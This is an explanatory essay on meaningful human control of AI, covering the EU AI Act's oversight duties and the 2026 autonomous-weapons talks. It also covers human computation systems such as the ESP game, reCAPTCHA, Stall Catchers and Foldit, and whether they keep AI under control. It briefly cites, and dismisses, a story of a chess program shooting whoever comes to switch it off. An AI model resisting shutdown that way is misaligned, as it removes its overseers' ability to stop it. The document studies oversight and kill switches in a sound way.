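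The drawback is that the people in control may be remote from those the machine affects. Neither the taxi's passenger nor the man crossing the road needs any control for the taxi to count as under meaningful human control. A system under such control may also serve a bad purpose, as the commander's weapon does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

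### Is the idea too vague?

Liu and Xu write that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and has been criticised by the United States as subjective and ambiguous. Their own chapter illustrates the ambiguity, because they use the term for a different recommendation from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. Liu and Xu would let AI handle routine tasks alone, but in high-risk operations, such as surgery or the use of autonomous weapons, they want it only to assist while people make the final decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility of a weapon that attacks without such a decision.

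There is also no agreed test for meaningful human control. Tracking requires "sufficient" responsiveness, and somebody has to decide how much is sufficient for each purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. Testers cannot try every situation a car might encounter, so they must estimate what it would do in the rest. Tracing is harder to test than tracking because it depends on what people understood and whether they felt responsible, which the machine's records do not show.

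One reply is that a loose term can be useful. Liu and Xu think it gives supporters and critics of autonomous technology a common position, which is a fair point about opening a negotiation but little help to an engineer or a judge. The better reply is to make the idea more precise. Veluwenkamp tries to remove an ambiguity from the account so that designers can apply it more easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed four properties that developers could aim for:

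- The system has an explicit set of morally sensitive situations in which it may operate, and it stays within them. The taxi firm might allow only streets and weather in which it has good evidence that the car protects pedestrians.
- People and AI have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's abilities. The firm's manager would not believe that the car sees things it misses.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
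- Clear links connect what the machine does with people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Engineers can build the first property quite directly, for example by programming a car not to leave approved streets. The other three depend at least as much on training and management. None of the four has a set threshold for being met, so they reduce the vagueness without removing it.

### Blame without control

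A company could also satisfy the demand for a responsible human by appointing someone who has no real control over the cars. Suppose the taxi firm pays a woman to monitor thirty cars from an office and has her sign a statement that she is responsible for them. If a car fails to brake, she has two seconds to notice and react. She is the easiest person to blame for the accident, although she could not have prevented it.

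Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven oppose this kind of blame. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and they argue that holding people responsible without the relevant kind of control is unfair and may be difficult to enforce in court. They also say that tracing is meant to ensure somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just to find a culprit afterwards.

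But the formal wording of their tracing condition mentions only understanding. A monitor who knew exactly how the cars would fail and that she would be blamed could meet it even if she had no power to change anything. The rule that responsibility should be proportional to ability and authority deals with this case better, because the monitor would bear a small share of the responsibility and whoever decided that one person could watch thirty cars would bear a much larger one.

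### Is political will the real obstacle?

In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) argue that there is not enough social and political will to make people accountable for the systems they build, own and operate. They doubt that the main difficulty is theoretical or technical, and consider the legal and engineering problems of control "fairly well understood".

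They argue that engineers can divide a system into modules and restrict what each can learn or change. A driverless car, for example, may contribute data about traffic, but it does not need to change how its navigation system chooses routes. Such restrictions also make learning faster, because the system has fewer possibilities to search. They dismiss the story of a chess program that shoots the person who comes to switch it off, because real chess programs have no representation of a power switch and no access to a gun.

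They argue on legal grounds that the responsibility must stay with people. Law works mostly by deterrence, which depends on wrongdoers being able to suffer, and they do not think anyone could build a machine that suffers as people do. They compare a legally responsible machine to a shell company, which separates the people who make the decisions from those who would bear the consequences.

This argument fits the taxi case well. The company could have used familiar methods to test the car away from crossings, keep it off wide roads and show the manager the failure data. If it did none of this, the failure was not caused by a lack of philosophy. The argument is weaker as a general claim. The chess program is safe largely because its task is narrow, and a system with a broad task needs access to many more things. Restricting a module also does not ensure that it has learned the right lesson,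 as the classifier that looked for snow shows.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has turned part of the idea into law. Its AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, as Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, explain in their review of 58 publications on the Act. Article 14 applies to the high-risk level. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

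- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

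The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, autonomy and context of use. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

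Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 does not require a human in the loop. A person on the loop can satisfy it if she understands the system and can step in. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that control need not mean approving each act. The article also gives overseers some protection against misplaced blame, because the provider has to make oversight possible. Calvano and colleagues likewise tie oversight to transparency, since people cannot correct a system whose output they cannot interpret. Experiments on supervision are needed to test whether overseers can do everything Article 14 lists.

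These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

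### The weapons talks in late 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. From 2024, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft it revised during the talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". A later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses much the same phrase. In March 2026, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that countries would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, as ThePrint reported.

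The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A few days later, in den Bosch presented the report and said that it required control and human judgement to ensure that such weapons comply with international law. States understood this requirement differently, according to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the wording created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

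Türkiye's point about constant control is compatible with the philosophical account, which does not require it either. Russia's position is harder to reconcile with any common standard. If each state decides for itself what counts as control, other states have little basis for saying a weapon lacks it.

A CCW review conference met from 16 November to decide what to do next. Campaigners wanted it to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.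 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not given an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Until states agree on something more specific, existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

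Bryson and Theodorou's diagnosis fits these talks fairly well. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch accuses some governments of using that rule to prevent progress. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW.

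## How does human computation work?

In human computation, people do part of a machine's work instead of supervising the machine. Software assigns the tasks and combines the answers. In his talk *Human Computation*, the computer scientist Luis von Ahn describes it as "utilizing human processing power to solve problems that computers cannot yet solve". His 2005 doctoral thesis used almost the same words and made the term popular.

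### From human computers to crowds

A computer was originally a person who calculated for a living. *Human Computation* (2011), a textbook by Law and von Ahn, traces the practice back to 1758, when three astronomers worked out the path of Halley's comet together. The Mathematical Tables Project, which began in 1938, employed more than 450 people unskilled in mathematics. They could do the work because the organisers broke each formula into simple sums and gave them a "computing plan", a sheet that spelled out every step. In some projects, two people did the same calculation separately and a third compared the results.

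Law and von Ahn base their definition on this history. They define computation as turning an input into an output by following a finite set of explicit instructions, and human computation as computation that people carry out. People who lend their home computers' spare processing power to a research project are therefore not doing human computation, because the machines do all the computing. Someone who carries a sensor around a city is not doing it either, unless she decides where and when to measure.

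Under von Ahn's definition, a task stops being human computation once a computer can do it, whereas under Law and von Ahn's it still counts as long as people are doing it. This makes Law and von Ahn's definition easier to apply over time.

Crowdsourcing, which means giving out tasks by open call, is one way to find people for human computation. A firm that hires ten translators through interviews and has software divide a text among them is doing human computation without crowdsourcing. Wikipedia is crowdsourced, but Quinn and Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, does not count it, mainly because its editors choose which articles to write, whereas in human computation the system directs the work. *Human Collaboration Reshaped*, by Bogner, Bry and colleagues, uses a broader definition that includes even drivers whose navigation apps report a traffic jam, although those drivers may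 not know that they are contributing.

Law and von Ahn distinguish human computation by its "explicit control" over who does what, and how. The designer has this control over the contributors, setting the goal and the limits while they perform single actions. Each contributor can stop contributing, but one person leaving rarely stops the system. Bogner and colleagues warn that the algorithms may control the collaboration more than the people in it would like.

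### The ESP game

Search engines in the early 2000s could not identify what a picture showed, so they relied on the text around it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a game that got people to label pictures without pay.

The ESP game pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same picture. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. Each types words until both have typed the same one, then they score points and move on to the next picture. They have two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 pictures. Players aren't asked to describe the picture, but it is all they have in common, so the easiest way to match is to type what it shows. If one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" and the other types "handbag" and "purse", the game records "purse" as a label.

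That word then becomes taboo for later pairs who see the picture, which pushes them towards less obvious words. The game retires a picture once it has so many taboo words that pairs keep passing on it.

Players could cheat by agreeing online to type "a" for every picture. Random pairing makes this difficult, and the server starts games only every 30 seconds, so friends who log in together are unlikely to be paired. If pairs suddenly agree much faster than usual, the server can replace their partners with recordings of earlier games. It can also wait until several pairs have agreed on a word before accepting it, although the version that von Ahn and Dabbish tested accepted a word after one match.

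In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced about 1.27 million labels for nearly 294,000 pictures. Fifteen people who had not played it looked at 20 of the pictures, with six labels each. They said they would use about 85% of the words to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that only 1.7% were unrelated to the picture. These 20 came from the pictures that already had more than five labels, so they may have been easier to label than most. Google licensed the game to improve its image search, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where von Ahn worked. EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013) records that Google closed its version in September 2011.

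Von Ahn and Dabbish wanted people playing a game to label images "without realizing they were doing so". Players chose to play, but many may not have known what their answers were for, and those who didn't know had no say in the system's purpose.

### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA asks website visitors to type distorted letters, to keep out automated programs. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimated in *reCAPTCHA* (2008) that people solved more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, and they used this work to transcribe old books and newspapers.

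Two text-recognition programs first read each scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or if the word is not in the dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious. A visitor to a website then sees a suspicious word next to a control word whose answer the system already has, without being told which is which. If she types the control word correctly, the system treats her as human and records her reading of the unknown word as a plausible guess.

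Each person's guess counts as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and a reading needs 2.5 votes to win. Two people who agree are enough if one of the programs also agrees with them. If neither program does, a third person must. About 68% of suspicious words needed only two people. If the first three people give the same answer and it matches neither program's guess, the word also becomes a control word, used to test later visitors. The system discards a word as unreadable if six people reject it before it has an accepted reading.

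Von Ahn and colleagues checked the method on 50 *New York Times* articles, the oldest from 1860. The method got 99.1% of the 24,080 words right, against 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. It made 216 errors, while the professional transcripts they used for comparison originally contained 189. In its first year, the system transcribed more than 440 million words.

### From a problem to an answer

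Both systems raised much the same design problems, starting with how to split the work. Smaller, clearer tasks are harder to misunderstand. Soylent, a word processor that sends text to paid workers for editing, has some workers find a mistake, others fix it and others check the fix. But Law and von Ahn call deciding how far to split a task "more an art than a science". It is easy to ask someone to look for suspicious behaviour on a security camera, but very hard to write steps that would cover every case.

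The system also has to get each task to a suitable person, either by assigning tasks or by letting people choose their own. Anyone can do many of these tasks, but a doctor will check a medical fact faster and more reliably than most people. A good design gives people only the work the machine can't handle, as reCAPTCHA did by sending out just the suspicious words.

People need a reason to take part. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, about 90% of tasks paid ten cents or less when Quinn and Bederson wrote their survey. They point out that money also gives people a reason to cheat, especially when they are anonymous. Other systems rely on enjoyment, public recognition or the wish to help. When the computer scientist Jim Gray disappeared on a sailing trip in 2007, over 12,000 volunteers searched more than 560,000 satellite images but did not find him.

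The best way to check and combine answers depends on the problem. Designers can choose a label by vote and average numerical estimates. In the search for Gray, one correct sighting would have been worth more than all the other answers together. Some systems let each person improve on the previous person's answer. When researchers tried this with badly distorted text, the results were sometimes very good, but their quality varied more than with the comparison method. Designers can also make cheating as much work as answering honestly, or have a second group rate the first group's answers.

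The last step is to pass the result to a machine. A search engine can look up the labels, or programmers can use them to train software. Several Mechanical Turk workers checked what was shown in each of the 1.2 million training pictures that organisers supplied for a 2010 image-recognition contest. Training was one of the aims from early on. The summary of von Ahn's 2007 NIPS talk, *Human Computation*, mentions collecting data "to teach computers many of these human talents".

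### Why voting works, and when it fails

Suppose that five volunteers sort photographs into dogs and wolves. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- All five are right in 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of cases.
- Exactly four are right in 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0% of cases, because any of the five could be the one who is wrong.
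- Exactly three are right in 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% of cases, because there are ten ways to choose the three.

These add up to 83.7%, so a majority vote of five mediocre judges is as accurate as one fairly good judge. With 25 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

This depends heavily on the volunteers making their mistakes independently. If four of them copy the first one's answer, the five votes contain one opinion, and the majority is right 70% of the time. This is a good reason to stop contributors from seeing each other's answers, as the ESP game does.

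Volunteers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they are looking at the same photographs. Suppose some of the wolves look so much like huskies that everybody gets them wrong. The volunteers do better on the other photographs, so each is still right 70% of the time overall, and their remaining mistakes are independent.

| Share of photographs that fool everyone | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
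|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% | 90% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |

A few misleading photographs hardly affect the group of five, but they limit what a larger group can achieve. In the bottom row, voting brings no improvement. A unanimous vote can also be wrong without any sign of error, because the volunteers all give the same wrong answer on the photographs that fool them.

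Voting can also make results less accurate. If each person is right only 40% of the time on a hard set of photographs, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time. People in real crowds share instructions, images and assumptions, so voting usually improves accuracy less than the simple calculation suggests. Better pictures or clearer instructions may then help more than extra people.

### Known answers and weighted votes

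Some contributors are much better than others. Quinn and Bederson report that a small number of people produced a large share of the bad work on Mechanical Turk. To find them, designers mix in gold-standard questions, whose answers they already have from a trusted source. Contributors can't tell which questions these are, so they have to take every question seriously. reCAPTCHA uses control words for the same purpose.

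A contributor who gets 18 of 20 gold-standard questions right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, but with so few questions, her true accuracy could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%. The questions also have to resemble the real work. Questions that contain only obvious dogs and wolves do not test whether a contributor can recognise a wolf that looks like a husky.

The system can give more weight to better contributors. If mistakes are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for someone with accuracy *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, and one who guesses at random gets zero. So if one 90% volunteer says "wolf" and five 60% volunteers say "dog", "wolf" wins, with about a 54% chance of being correct.

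When there are too few known answers, software can estimate accuracy from how often people agree. It starts with the majority answer to each question and scores each contributor against it. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to contributors with better scores, and repeats this until the results settle. Quinn and Bederson cite work by Ipeirotis that used a method of this kind, expectation maximisation, to estimate the quality of workers' answers and the types of error they made. Shared error is again the weakness, because if most people mistake the same wolves for dogs, the software will mark down the few who got them right.

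### Stall Catchers

Stall Catchers is an online game that applies these methods to Alzheimer's research. Researchers at Cornell University found that in mice bred to develop a form of the disease, white blood cells block about 2% of the brain's capillaries, its smallest blood vessels. When the researchers stopped the cells from sticking, blood flow improved and the mice did better on memory tests within hours. Studying the blockages further meant examining thousands of vessels one at a time, so the Human Computation Institute turned the job into a game in 2016.

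A volunteer watches a short microscope clip of blood vessels in a living mouse's brain, with one vessel outlined. A dye makes the liquid part of the blood glow, and blood cells show up as dark patches. The volunteer marks the vessel as flowing if the patches move, or stalled if they stay in the same place.

Several people judge each vessel, and the system combines their answers into a single crowd answer. The game uses some clips with known answers to teach volunteers and to estimate how well each of them spots stalls. Volunteers who are better at spotting stalls have more influence on the crowd answer.

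Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of skill here because stalls are rare. Someone who marked every vessel as flowing would be right 98% of the time but never find a stall. Even a crowd that correctly classified 95% of stalled vessels and 95% of flowing ones would raise many false alarms. Among 1,000 vessels, it would find 19 of the 20 stalls but also flag 49 flowing ones. It therefore makes sense for trained researchers to check the vessels that the crowd flags, which is much less work than checking all of them.

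*A More Fruitful Union*, an interview published by BrightFocus, a foundation that funds Alzheimer's research, suggests that people may do better than machines at this task because human vision works closely with reasoning, so people interpret what a pattern means as well as noticing it. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

The volunteers' answers have contributed to published research. Bracko, Vinarcsik and colleagues (2019) list "Stall Catchers contributors" as a co-author of their study of mice on a high-fat diet. The diet made some signs of the disease worse but did not increase the number of stalled capillaries, so stalls probably do not explain the link between the diet and the disease. This useful negative result depended on the volunteers missing few stalls.

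### Foldit

In Foldit, a game that a University of Washington team released in 2008, players contribute solutions rather than judgements. They pull, twist and rearrange a three-dimensional model of a protein on screen. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what it does. There are far too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all.

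The game scores each shape rather than taking a vote. It uses the energy formula from Rosetta, a protein-modelling program, because a protein's natural shape is usually the one with the lowest energy. Finding a good shape is hard, but software can easily calculate the energy of every shape players try. One excellent solution is enough, however many players fail, so mistakes that players share matter less than in Stall Catchers. But a mistake in the formula would matter a great deal. If the formula gave a wrong shape the best score, the most skilful players would be the most likely to find that shape.

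Law and von Ahn report that most players, including people with little scientific background, could substantially improve badly folded proteins. They also report that players were willing to make a shape temporarily worse to reach a better one later, whereas the program tended to make small adjustments and ended up with more conservative solutions. In 2010, Cooper and colleagues published a test on ten proteins whose structures the players could not look up. The players did clearly better than Rosetta on five and about as well on three.

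Foldit's best-known discovery followed in 2011. Scientists had tried for more than a decade to work out the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Within about three weeks, players produced a model good enough for the scientists to complete the structure from their X-ray measurements. The scientists could also use these measurements to check the model independently of the game's score.

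Players later designed new proteins too. In a study published in 2019, researchers made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory. All of them had looked good enough on screen to be worth making, but 56 folded into stable proteins and the rest did not.

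## Why was human computation proposed as a safer path than autonomous AI?

Human computation appealed to some people worried about AI because a system that depends on people for its hardest steps seems unlikely to escape their control. *The power of crowds*, the best-known statement of this hope, was published in *Science* on 1 January 2016 and proposed that networks of people and computers could work on problems such as climate change, disease and war. It was written by Pietro Michelucci, director of the Human Computation Institute, and Janis Dickinson, who directed the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's citizen science, in which public volunteers collect or analyse data.

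Michelucci had already connected human computation with catastrophic risk in a 2013 manifesto. He wrote that technology had contributed to the grave risks facing humanity and might also help solve them. He drew on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to overtake human intelligence, and on the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose essay *Why the future doesn't need us* took a much darker view of such technologies. Michelucci thought human computation could help reduce future risks. He also wanted the field to have a formal definition and more mature methods, partly so that people would use it responsibly.

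### A working model of the world

Michelucci and Dickinson were interested in "wicked problems", which have many interacting parts and respond to attempted solutions in unexpected ways. Live Science's *Computers Plus Crowds Could Tackle World's Toughest Problems* gives their example of aid money sent after a natural disaster, which can encourage corruption that then holds up the relief effort. Splitting the work into small independent tasks, as reCAPTCHA does, helps little here because the difficulty is in how the parts affect each other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can humans and machines work together to tackle 'wicked' challenges?* quotes them calling microtasking alone "inadequate for addressing wicked problems".

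They proposed a detailed computer simulation that many people would build together. Michelucci compared it to the city-building game SimCity, "but a thousand times more detailed", with live data from internet-connected sensors. Doctors would enter their diagnostic methods, and farmers would report on local pests. Michelucci also called it a "dynamic Wikipedia", according to the journalist Victoria Turk in *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI*. An engineer could add a working engine, and others could try new fuels in it and see the results. People would test and revise their ideas in the simulation, then apply the best ones in the real world.

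Michelucci described to Live Science how a crowd might work on climate change. First, 100 people divide the task "halt climate change" into two kinds of solution, such as biological and physical ones. The computer sends each proposal to 100 more people, who evaluate it. It then sends each idea to another 100 people, who break it down further or suggest something specific, such as painting roofs white to reflect sunlight. Experts can step in at any stage to explain difficult points.

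The number of judgements needed grows quickly. If the first 100 people make 100 different proposals, evaluating them takes 10,000 judgements. If the computer keeps every proposal and sends each one to 100 people for specific solutions, it could receive 10,000 solutions, which would take a million judgements to evaluate in the same way. In practice, the software would have to drop most ideas early. Someone would have to write the rule for dropping them, and because nobody could read every idea, that rule would greatly influence the result.

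Some parts of the plan existed in 2016. YardMap, a Cornell website launched in 2012, let people map conservation work one piece of land at a time and build on each other's contributions. In the Polymath Project, people working together online helped prove an 80-year-old mathematical theorem. But a simulation of the world is far more ambitious than either. Michelucci and Dickinson acknowledged that human computation needed many improvements first, and Dickinson said researchers still had many questions about how people behave in these systems.

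### From indispensable to in control

Turk reports that Michelucci came to human computation after seeing only "incremental" progress in AI. Michelucci described human computation as "like cheating at artificial intelligence", because the designer takes an AI algorithm and has a person do the part that computers can't. He thought this could soon achieve what AI might do only in the distant future. He also told Live Science that because people would take part in these systems and have a stake in them, "we can better ensure that we remain in control".

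A page from IE University puts the safety argument more bluntly. It says machines are unlikely to become smart enough to be a threat "because people will be inside the system to stop them". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Machines cannot do certain hard steps, so people must do them.
2. The system therefore cannot work without people.
3. People who are indispensable to a system can keep it to their purposes or stop it.

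Michelucci did not rely on this argument alone. Turk reports that he wanted people to keep control of the overall goals, and that his motto was "always build in a kill switch". He would hardly have needed to ask for both kinds of control separately if putting people inside a system guaranteed them.

In 2016, it was reasonable to say that machines needed people for many hard steps. But *Human Computation and Convergence* (Michelucci, 2015) had predicted that as machines became more sophisticated, people's role would move towards their most complex abilities, such as abstraction and creativity. Even if people remain indispensable, the argument has a problem, because being indispensable gives them much less control than it seems to.

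### Why indispensable people may have little power

A system that needs people may not need any particular person. If one visitor refuses to solve a reCAPTCHA, the software can show the same word to the next one. The visitor also loses access to the website, so she loses more by refusing than the system does. Contributors would have to stop work together to use their power, but most cannot contact each other. Bogner and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk find it difficult to organise, which leaves them much weaker than the people who post the tasks. Some workers have used Turkopticon, a website for reviewing those people, to help each other avoid unfair ones, but this does not give them a say in what the work is for.

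The history of human computation also shows that a system can depend on people without giving them control over it. The Mathematical Tables Project needed its human computers to produce every table, but they followed a computing plan that somebody else had written. Factories, armies and plantations have also depended entirely on people who had little control over them.

The most active contributors are an exception. Michelucci and Dickinson observed that in most human computation projects, a small number of people do most of the work. If a few dozen experienced volunteers left a project like Stall Catchers together, the researchers would notice, so they have good reason to listen to complaints before that happens. Committed volunteers who know each other therefore probably have the most power, and anonymous people solving CAPTCHAs the least.

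Contributors also need to know when to stop a system. A woman buying a concert ticket online may have to select every picture that contains a traffic light. hCaptcha, a later service of this kind, sells such labels to customers, who use them to train their own AI models. Her answers might help a driverless car stop at junctions or help someone identify the street in a surveillance photograph, but she sees the same nine pictures in either case. If she objects to surveillance, she cannot tell when to refuse, and even if she does refuse, she cannot withdraw the answers she has already given.

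Contributing to a system is different from governing it. A contributor performs steps, whereas someone who governs the system decides what it is for, what it may not do, and when it should stop. One person can do both, but contributing does not in itself give someone the power to govern. *Synthesis and Taxonomy of Human Computation* (Michelucci, 2013) defines the field broadly as human participation in computational systems, together with the information and capabilities that result. A system can meet that definition even if its participants control only their own answers.

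Wikipedia is a good test of this distinction. Michelucci and Dickinson used it as a familiar example of human computation, but Quinn and Bederson do not count it as one, largely because its contributors choose what to write about and settle most of the rules among themselves. The "dynamic Wikipedia" would give people this kind of power only if its designers copied Wikipedia's self-government as well as its openness to contributions.

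Projects can also keep volunteers active without sharing power with them. For *Turning crowds into communities*, Baudry, Tancoigne and Strasser studied three online citizen science platforms and interviewed their managers. They distinguish two pure forms of government, one based on participants' self-interest and the other on universal norms of science. Either could produce a loyal and productive community while managers still decide which questions to study.

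### When everyone is in the loop and nobody is in control

François Bry, one of Bogner's co-authors, included in his lecture material on the ethics of human computation a more serious problem for the safety argument than the risk that algorithms will control the contributors. In many systems, people submit opinions, the software combines them and displays the result, and the result changes what people think before they submit again.

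This cycle can improve a Wikipedia article until its editors more or less agree, but it can also produce a bubble. Bogner and colleagues, who count markets as human computation systems, trace bubbles from the Dutch tulip mania of the seventeenth century to the subprime mortgage crisis. Traders see a price rising and buy in the hope of selling for more, which makes it rise further. Even if a person decides on every purchase, the bubble can still form. The market cannot run without its traders, and any of them could stop buying, yet together they keep the bubble going until enough of them lose confidence and it collapses.

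People inside a system may therefore fail to restrain it, and can even make it go wrong, especially if each of them responds sensibly to what the others seem to be doing. Designers can weaken this effect by hiding other people's answers, as the ESP game does, but the proposal for climate change depends on people seeing and improving each other's ideas.

Bogner and colleagues want society to restore some control over systems such as search engines and social media by auditing their results. They argue that the mathematical models are mostly too complex for people to understand fully, and that leaving the judgement to experts would weaken democracy. A public audit could use human computation, which would give some power to people who are affected by a system but never contributed to it. However, an audit of results can only find harm after it has begun. Bogner and colleagues also insist that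 machines should never make the final decision about people's fates, whether in choosing job candidates or military targets.

### Whose kill switch?

Human computation systems are under human control in the sense that their designers and operators are human, but the same is true of most software. An operator with a kill switch can stop a system whether people or machines do its hard steps, so the switch provides the control and the human contributors add little to it.

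Human steps provide some safety. They limit how fast a system can work and, because at least one person sees each of those steps, how far it can go without anyone noticing. A network of people and modest software also contains no superintelligent machine, but this is an advantage over building one only if human computation replaces more autonomous AI. Much human computation has instead supplied the labels that train AI.

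Michelucci and Dickinson also recognised that the people in charge might be the danger. Turk reports that they warned in their article about "disinformation engineering", which means designing a human computation system to "incite panic, steal information, or manipulate behavior". One contributor could translate a sentence, another could choose the more striking of two photographs, and a third could rate headlines, all without learning that they were helping to produce a false report of an epidemic. A kill switch would not protect against this, because the person holding it would want the report to spread.

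### People as processing nodes

The language of the field may have made these problems easier to overlook. In *Human-Computer Interaction issues in Human Computation*, a chapter in a handbook edited by Michelucci, Reeves criticises the habit of describing people as parts of a computer. Von Ahn and Dabbish had called players "processing nodes for problems that computers cannot yet solve". The usual questions about such a node are whether it is accurate and what will keep it working. Reeves found no sense of participatory design, in which users help to design the system. He agrees with Quinn and Bederson that designers should consider ethics and working conditions first instead of evaluating them afterwards.

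Reeves also argues that the description is wrong about how people behave. He and his colleagues built Eyespy, a mobile game in which players photographed landmarks for other players to find. Successful players used local knowledge to choose landmarks and took photographs that a stranger would recognise. They were thinking about the people who would see the pictures, which is different from turning an input into an output. In his view, players of the ESP game likewise work out a shared meaning.

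Reeves argues that people may act very differently depending on whether a task is presented as paid work or as a contribution to science. If he is right, what people are told about a task matters for more than ethics, because hiding its purpose could make their answers worse. This gives designers a practical reason to be open, though a limited one, since some tasks, such as reading a distorted word, probably produce much the same results whatever people think they are for.

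### A new kind of ethical review

Michelucci later worked on some of these problems. Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci (2020), in *Human computation requires and enables a new approach to ethical review*, argue that the existing system of research ethics does not suit human computation. In the United States, institutional review boards check studies involving human subjects, mostly by standards that come from biomedical research. But a citizen scientist may be a researcher, a subject or both. Players of Stall Catchers help with research by looking for stalled blood vessels, but they became subjects when the game's developers gave them an AI assistant and surveyed them to learn when they trusted it.

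Vepřek and colleagues invited volunteers and project organisers to discuss their values in an online forum, where respect, inclusion and transparency were among those that emerged. They then proposed four changes to ethical review:

- The reviewer works with the researchers to meet the ethical guidelines instead of looking for faults in their application.
- The process is open, with a public record of the issues and how people resolved them.
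- A new project can reuse designs that reviewers have already approved, so they examine only what is different.
- A panel meets only for unclear cases, and it includes volunteers from the human computation community.

They had begun to build this into a platform called Civium. A reviewer could enter a working copy of an experiment and see it as a participant would, instead of imagining it from a written description. If a case revealed a gap in the guidelines, the decision could lead to changing them.

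This last feature is the strongest part of the proposal because it gives contributors a share in governing, by letting them help set limits that apply to later projects. The reviewer's new role is weaker. Vepřek and colleagues promise researchers "a clear path to approval" once they agree with the reviewer, and a reviewer whose job is to help a project through may find it hard to reject one. The reviewer also decides when to involve the community, so volunteers might never hear about a case that the reviewer thinks is clear. The process also suits research better than it suits companies that sell labels, which may have little reason to submit to it. Michelucci and Dickinson had warned in 2016 that contributors needed protection from exploitation, and such companies often employ the workers most at risk.

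### Giving volunteers more agency

Hybrid intelligence combines people and AI and aims to do better than either alone. Rafner and colleagues, including Michelucci, applied the idea to citizen science in *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence* (2021). They wanted projects to value people's agency as well as their productivity, and thought citizen science was a good place to test ways of doing this because it already puts participants at the centre. They sorted projects by how digital they were and by how much knowledge or experience they required, then considered which kinds of interaction between people and AI would suit each.

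Foldit gives players more agency by letting them write small programs, called recipes, that automate some of their moves and can be shared with other players. Players decide which parts of the work to automate, and can change or stop a recipe when they dislike the result. Someone who marks a blood vessel as flowing or stalled has no comparable choice. But scientists still choose most of the proteins that Foldit's players work on, and supply the scoring formula. This kind of agency gives people much better control over their own work, but only some projects will extend it to the goals. Rafner and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody had a clear method for combining human and artificial intelligence effectively.

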